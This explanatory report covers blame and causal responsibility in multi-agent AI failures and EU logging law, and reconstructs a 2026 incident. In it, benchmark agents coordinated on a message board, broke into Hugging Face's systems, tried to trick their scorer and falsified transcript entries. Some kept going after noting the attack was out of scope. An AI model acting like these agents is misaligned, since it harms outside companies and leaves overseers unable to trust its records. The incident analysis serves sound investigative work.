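| System builder | Its instructions let the checker approve an unread page | Yes, if it had agreed to build a checker that opens the page | Some, if its own tests had shown the problem | Probably to the retailer, under their contract |
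| Retailer | It gave the software access to payments | Yes, if its own rules required a person to approve $480 | Some, if it skipped reasonable tests | Answers to the customer and to regulators |
| Owner of the policy page | Left the old page in the search index | Yes, if removing it was part of the job | Depends on whether they knew that agents searched the index | Usually falls on the employer |
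| Supervisor | Could have stopped the payment, if it reached them | Yes, if they had to review it and didn't | Little, if they had seconds to decide | Usually falls on the employer |

Replay can test only the first column. The developer can rerun the system with the old page removed from the index, but the result won't show whose job it was to remove it. That depends on contracts and job descriptions, which are not in the trace. (The benchmark rule that blames the checker because catching errors was its job already applies the second kind of responsibility to software.)

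Any of the four can apply without the others. The customer's request was a cause of the refund, but the customer did nothing wrong by asking. A supervisor who ignored the review queue all day failed in their role even if this payment never entered the queue. A company can also be liable for a mistake that no individual is to blame for. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website's chatbot misdescribed the refund rules for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

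### Putting a number on causal responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure the first kind of responsibility. Start from what actually happened, and let k be the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on this one cause. Then:

```
degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)
```

Anything that wasn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For example, when a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. At 11–0, five other votes would have to change before a single voter could reverse the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

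Suppose the retailer replaced its single checker with five agents that vote on each refund, and a majority decides:

| Vote for the refund | Other votes that must change first (k) | Degree for each yes-voter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.67 |

If the vote is 4 to 1 for the refund, one yes-voter changing to no would still leave a majority of 3 to 2. If another yes-voter had already voted no, the same change would have stopped the refund, so k is 1. If the vote is 5 to 0, two others have to change first, so k is 2. An agent that voted no has a responsibility of 0 for the refund in every case.

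The last column shows that these numbers aren't shares of a fixed total, so they aren't a suitable basis for splitting a $480 bill. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree doesn't behave like a probability, even though it always lies between 0 and 1.

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. In a vote of 1,001 to none, however, each voter's degree of responsibility is only 1/501, so a company could similarly make every checker in a system look almost irrelevant by adding more of them.

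In the original refund run, the search error and the missed check each get a degree of 1, because correcting either would have stopped the payment. In the variant where either the old page or the memory note alone would have led to the payment, each gets 1/2. But the customer's request also gets 1, because there would have been no refund without it, so the measure can't distinguish a mistake from an ordinary precondition.

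Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which accounts for what a person knew. It is the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations the person thought possible before acting. For example, suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that legal arguments may depend on what a person should have known, in which case the average should use what the person should have believed.

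At the failure rates in the replay example, leaving the old page in the index gives each similar request a 9% chance of ending in a wrong refund, and removing the page would prevent that outcome. If the employee who left it there should have known those rates, their degree of blame for a wrong refund on any one request is 0.09. Their degree of blame for at least one wrong refund in 100 such requests is 1 − 0.91¹⁰⁰, or more than 0.999. The omission is the same in both calculations, so anyone who reports a degree of blame needs to state exactly which outcome it is for.

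Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and they acknowledge that moral judgments seem to need both.

### Allowing for chance and ability

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, also consider that actions can have random results and that some agents are better able than others to prevent harm, both of which matter for AI agents.

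In Mu and Najib's example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, so only the other 88 percentage points are anyone's responsibility. Mu and Najib divide these with the Shapley value, which assigns 64 points to the first car and 24 to the second. The first car gets more because it was more likely to stop if it braked.

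The refund needs two more invented figures. Suppose that a better query would have cut the search's error rate from 30% to 10%, and that a checker that opened every page would have missed 5% of errors instead of 30%. In 1,000 similar requests, the expected numbers of wrong refunds are:

```
Both behave as they did                      90
Search as it was, checker at its best        15
Checker as it was, search at its best        30
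Both at their best                            5
```

Of the 90 wrong refunds, 85 were avoidable. The method assigns 50 of these to the checker and 35 to the search, because the checker had more room to improve. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these numbers have a meaningful sum, which is the 85 avoidable refunds.

The weakness is that inability counts as an excuse. If the checker could never have missed fewer than 30% of errors, its share would fall to zero and the search would be assigned all 60 avoidable refunds. That may be a fair share for the checker, but the model leaves out whoever chose such a poor one. An investigator could add the retailer as a player, with the choice of checker as its action. Mu and Najib don't claim to formalize moral responsibility. They offer a definition with worked examples and proofs, which don't show whether people would find the resulting shares fair.

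### When nobody seems to be at fault

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Government decisions pass through so many officials that it can be hard to name anyone who is morally responsible for the result. The same difficulty arises in the refund system. The page's owner may not have known that agents searched the index, the builder may have assumed that the index held only current pages, and the supervisor may have trusted the checker.

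Thompson replies that we should still judge individuals. He rejects both blaming whoever is in charge and blaming only the organization as a whole. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they can't plead ignorance or compulsion, even if others also contributed.

That works for a builder that saw the checker approve unread pages in testing. It works less well if each party was reasonably unaware of what the others were doing, because then everyone has an excuse. In a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson proposes making people responsible in advance for the design of the process. The retailer could do this by naming one person to make sure that the index contains only policies in force. If that person has the necessary time and access, they no longer have a good excuse for assuming that someone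 else was checking.

The responsibility gap is a different problem because it could arise even with only one person involved. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge of it and control over it. The makers and operators of machines that learn can't, in principle, predict everything those machines will do. Matthias concludes that, under traditional ideas of responsibility, nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the machines' behaviour.

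The strongest part of this argument is that nobody chose or foresaw this particular approval, but a retailer can know that errors will happen without predicting a specific one. It can measure how often the checker misses an error, limit what the software may pay, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Deborah Johnson similarly replies in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, and that the technology doesn't make one inevitable.

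This reply seems right for refunds, where the retailer can test the system on thousands of past requests. It is less convincing for a kind of failure that no reasonable test would have revealed. Society can still hold the company liable in such cases without settling whether anyone deserves blame.

### Connecting an agent's action to a person's authority

Before anyone can judge the people involved, the record has to show who they are. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that "the agent's identity" might refer to:

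- the model, meaning its weights and architecture
- the configured agent, with its system prompt and tools
- the running instance, meaning the specific process that acted
- the delegated authority, meaning what a person or organization allowed it to do

The trace of the refund run might cover the first three and still not show who allowed the software to pay $480. For that, the retailer needs a record of each grant of authority, such as:

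```
Grant 1   Head of customer service → refund system
          May read policy pages and refund up to $500 per order

Grant 2   Refund system → orchestrator, for this run (under grant 1)
          May read policy pages and refund up to $500 on this order

Grant 3   Orchestrator → checker (under grant 2)
          May read policy pages
```

Each grant should also have a signature, a start time and an end time, and each action should link to the grant it relied on. Investigators could then trace the payment back through grants 2 and 1 to the head of customer service. Otsuka and colleagues explain that a delegation may narrow permissions but must never widen them. If the checker had tried to issue a refund, the payment tool could have rejected the request.

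Current practice falls short of this. In figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared access keys. A log of payments made with a shared key may not show which agent paid. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, handles a single delegation well but has no way to chain several. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues had found no deployed standard for verifying such chains. The retailer can build its own way to verify them within one system, but it will have trouble when a subagent belongs to another company.

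A complete chain of grants identifies who gave the software its authority, but it doesn't show whether the software used that authority as they intended. The orchestrator was allowed to refund up to $500 and refunded $480, so every automatic check would pass. The head of customer service presumably meant "if the policy allows it", but a payment tool can't easily enforce that condition. Finding out whether the refund met it still requires the kind of investigation described in earlier sections.

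### What EU law requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. Ordinary refunds don't seem to be covered, but if the retailer used a similar system to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that system probably would be.

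The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. Four articles matter most for explanations:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
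| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | The same date |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee the system | The same date |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, though with little effect so far |

The European Parliament and Council postponed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which sets the dates for the first three. For high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety law, such as those in medical devices, the deadline is 2 August 2028.

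Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, including the database searched and the people who verified the result. Those two details would be just as useful for the refund. Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 19* requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it.

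*Article 26* requires the deployer to give the people who oversee the system the competence, training, authority and support they need, which affects how we should judge the supervisor. If the retailer gave its supervisor 400 approvals an hour to handle, much of the fault for an error the supervisor missed would lie with the retailer.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The 2026 amendment didn't postpone this right, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them don't start until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of systems already on the market by then, unless the design later changes significantly. So probably almost nobody can use Article 86 yet. AlgoSoc also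 criticises the right as narrow and overshadowed by an older one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The GDPR already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in case C-203/22, which it summarized in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

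In a passage quoted by datenschutz notizen, a data-protection blog, the court requires an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. So if the retailer's software had applied the old 60-day rule, an explanation that described only the current 30-day policy would be wrong. The court also rejects handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail as ways to comply. It suggests that telling people how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. That is a counterfactual claim, so the company would need to have tested it.

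A company can't withhold information simply by claiming it is a trade secret. According to MLex, the company has to give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

It is uncertain whether the GDPR right would cover a $480 refund. An automated demand for the money back is more likely to count as significant, but if a member of staff really made the decision to demand it, that decision wasn't solely automated.

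### Where the rules fit several suppliers badly

The AI Act's retention duties cover only logs under a company's own control. In the instalment system, the retailer might hold the orchestrator's log, the builder might hold the checker's log, and the model provider might hold the reasoning. Each could keep its part for six months while no one keeps the identifiers that link them. Article 12 doesn't mention such identifiers, although a regulator could argue that a high-risk system isn't traceable without them.

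From December 2027, the Act will require companies that supply models, tools or other components for a high-risk system listed in Annex III to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The original Act already contained this rule, but the 2026 amendment added AI models to the items it lists and introduced a specific fine for breaking it. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. The rule is also designed for companies that know about each other beforehand, so it doesn't fit cases where an orchestrator finds another company's agent online and delegates a task to it within seconds.

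Another exception applies when someone else turns a company's product into a high-risk system. The company must normally share documentation, known failure modes and technical access with the new provider, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers of general-purpose agents have an obvious reason to include that restriction in their terms.

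The exemption for older systems is also hard to apply when parts change at different times. If the model provider updates the checker's model, the retailer may not know whether the update counts as a significant change in the system's design, or even that it happened.

Both rights to an explanation start from one identifiable decision. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the decision, even if a supplier holds the evidence. Under the GDPR, the duty falls on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the personal data. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, as Arthur Cox summarizes it, the court held that a supplier's credit score can itself be the automated decision if the company using it "draws strongly" on it. A scoring company therefore can't avoid the rules by leaving the final step to its client. In a system whose three agents are run by three companies, the orchestrator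 may draw strongly on the checker's approval, and the checker on the subagent's report. The judgment doesn't settle how many decisions there are in that case, or which company must explain each one.

Until the rules become clearer, the retailer has to rely largely on its contracts with suppliers. Each supplier could agree to pass on the trace ID, keep its logs for as long as a customer can dispute a decision, give notice of model changes, and rerun its own component when the retailer investigates a complaint.

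## A full reconstruction of the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The refund run had three agents, and the retailer knew how they were connected. In summer 2026, investigators had to explain the joint behaviour of about 1,200 agents that nobody had meant to connect.

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and return a "flag", a string that proves it got in. The agents were meant to work alone, but between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its production systems. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

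OpenAI's technical report on the incident and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) both came out on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the quotations are paraphrases. The investigators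 say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

### Finding out how much of the record was missing

Each transcript contained one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

To check how much of the attack these transcripts covered, the investigators later took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and could trace 25% to their writers. The search for signs of intrusion used to choose the transcripts had missed most of the relevant activity.

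For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. This brought the total to about 1,300, allowing for overlap. The investigators then traced another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them. For six more, they identified the likely agent but not the action. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of it.

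The second figure is lower because many transcripts had gaps or ended early. With a sample of 100, finding 99 of the writers is compatible with a true share as low as about 94.5%, and finding 93 of the actions is compatible with a true share between 86% and 97%. The test covers only messages on the main board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though the investigators think this was a small minority of the relevant communication.

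The transcripts didn't give times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them. They used the moments when an agent had looked up the real time as fixed points, and spaced the actions between them evenly. To test the method, they hid known times and predicted them from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the real time.

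Known times tend to cluster, so this mostly tested stretches where times were easy to estimate. The worst error was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The order of the main events seems secure because they were hours or days apart. The estimates are less reliable for determining which of two agents acted first when they acted minutes apart.

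About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. The falsifications that investigators found were all small tests and easy to recognize, but their automatic search had missed several of them, and larger falsifications might have been harder to detect. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent such falsification, so investigators need to compare an agent's record with one the agent can't reach, such as the logs of the company it attacked.

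OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may concern different copies of the record, but neither report explains the difference.

### Using AI agents to read the transcripts

Three people couldn't read this much text in six days, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and often managed large teams of subagents. The investigators read many messages themselves, along with selected parts of transcripts. They used three methods of classification:

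- **Text patterns for the type of message.** Messages usually began with a recognizable word, such as one for asking or answering. Fixed patterns sorted about 93% of the board's 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, which made up 5,855 files in all. About 37,600 entries shared information or ideas, and 19,300 were questions or requests. Other people could check these rules, but they detect only a message's form.
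- **Context for its purpose.** Messages were hard to understand alone. For each stretch of transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages that the agent wrote and the ten most important that it read, and summarized what they meant in context. Software then matched writers with readers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the resulting 110,000 or so messages into 56 kinds of work.
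- **Sweeps for particular behaviour.** In each of twelve sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript looking for one thing, such as participation in the attack. It listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of others, and wrote a report.

The second method did the most to explain joint behaviour. Each agent's transcript recorded a separate run and had no built-in links to the others. The investigators added the links afterwards by matching the messages one agent wrote with those another read, much as a provenance graph would. However, the total of 110,000 is too high, partly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post. The classifier also repeatedly confused attempts to falsify transcripts with attempts to trick the benchmark's scorer, so the investigators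 merged the two categories.

The sweeps are better evidence that something happened than that it didn't. One sweep looked for agents that tried to alert a human. It returned ten hits, of which three to six were real, and in each real one the agent considered alerting someone but didn't. A person can check ten hits, but to find out how many cases the sweep missed, someone would have to read a random sample of transcripts in full, which is hardly practical when they are this long.

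Wijk and colleagues call their analysis agents "often-unreliable". One left out a large amount of data when making an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's deception of Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may make the agents look better than they should.

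The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had to accept much of this without checking it. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

There was also a conflict of interest, in a sense, because GPT-5.6 Sol had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Having another developer's model analyse a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed it.

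### How the attack grew

The reconstruction gives this order of events:

1. **8 July, evening.** An agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
2. **9 July.** A second agent with the same task took over the first one's research and began assigning work to others. Most of the work was on ways to trick the scorer.
3. **10 July.** Some agents began trying to get access to private datasets on Hugging Face.
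4. **11 July.** One agent reported a breakthrough. The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.
5. **12 July, early morning.** Many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack.
6. **13 July.** Hugging Face locked out those that remained.

Many messages contained the word PHASEONE, which the investigators initially took for a phase in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually meant the second agent in the list. That agent and its predecessor had both named themselves after their shared task.

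The mistake could have changed the explanation, because messages containing PHASEONE would suggest a plan that many agents had adopted if it was a phase, but would show one agent giving instructions if it was a name. By the third visit, the investigators could trace almost any message to its writer, which made them more confident that a name on the board usually referred to one agent.

This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that led back to the coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

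The figure measures how far the coordinator's assignments spread, not their effect, since many agents were already working on the same projects when it began assigning tasks. This coordinator also wasn't one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. It sent some assignments related to the attack, but seemed to stop pursuing it when they turned up nothing useful.

### Why the agents joined

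An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and labelled the reasons they gave. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
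| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the software it had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so orders from coordinators don't seem to explain most of the joining.

Without the reasoning, it would also be puzzling that agents spent days trying to trick the scorer when they had worked out, within hours of the first message, how to produce flags it would have accepted. The reasoning shows that they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's version did no such check. Much of the agents' joint effort therefore came from a false belief that spread on the board.

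The two reports differ on the main motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Cotra, quoted in Platformer, says most of the attackers wanted to learn about the scorer, "not to get answer keys". The table can't settle this, because most of the agents mentioned both motives. When the analysis agent had to choose one primary motive, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. The investigators say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the labels carefully. Their account seems better supported than OpenAI's, but it isn't conclusive.

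The right remedy depends on why a model acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a simple block may be enough if the model was merely confused, but a model that intends to subvert its overseers will get around the block. Confusion about what the task allowed doesn't explain this attack. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended. One noted that the attack was out of scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

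These are still only stated reasons. To test what influenced the agents, the investigators would have had to rerun them without the board's messages, but they couldn't do this for the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Rerunning the GPT-5.6 Sol agents would mainly have shown what influenced the other 5%.

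The investigators also don't know why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, though they suspect something outside the agents ended the runs. They aren't sure why agents that tried to falsify their recorded actions seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. One OpenAI researcher noted that training agents to collaborate could explain why they acted on requests from strangers, but investigating that was outside the agreed scope.

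### What OpenAI's report explains

The two reports mostly answer different questions:

| Question | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agents work together? | In detail, with extracts from messages and reasoning | In outline |
| How did they get into Hugging Face? | Partly, relying on the two companies' timelines | In technical detail |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Out of scope | From a review of past training runs |
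| Why did nobody stop it earlier? | Out of scope | Lists several warnings and the responses to them |

Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. This makes the report's claims about the models' motives harder to check.

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to use. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded such behaviour.

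This explanation of where the behaviour came from is plausible, but it is correlational and relies on OpenAI's own analysis, which the outside investigators had no mandate to check.

The evidence that impossible tasks played a role is stronger. No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, so models may have answered some of those by cheating. Agents that had more room to reason also used the board more often.

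The closest thing to a causal test is an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident. It measures how often agents on ExploitGym tasks compromise systems outside the task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested, so the result may not apply to the one that led the attack.

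The report's account of earlier warnings describes causes of the attack that wouldn't appear in any agent's transcript. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it shouldn't have had. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents hadn't recognized the significance of the agents' communication. This part of the report is probably more useful than any analysis of the agents for deciding who should answer for the attack.

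### The access that outside investigators wanted

METR's list of publications dates its proposal for investigating such incidents to 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR wanted investigators to look for the motives behind the behaviour and for how training and deployment produced those motives.

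The OpenAI investigation met some of these conditions. The investigators eventually got nearly complete transcripts and spoke to staff, but they couldn't run the main model or search its training data for similar incidents. METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, which would test OpenAI's explanation directly. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

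Critics also question how independent the work was. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objects that OpenAI had broad editorial control. The investigators say that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. In September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to any information.

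Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and that has the staff to examine the systems involved.
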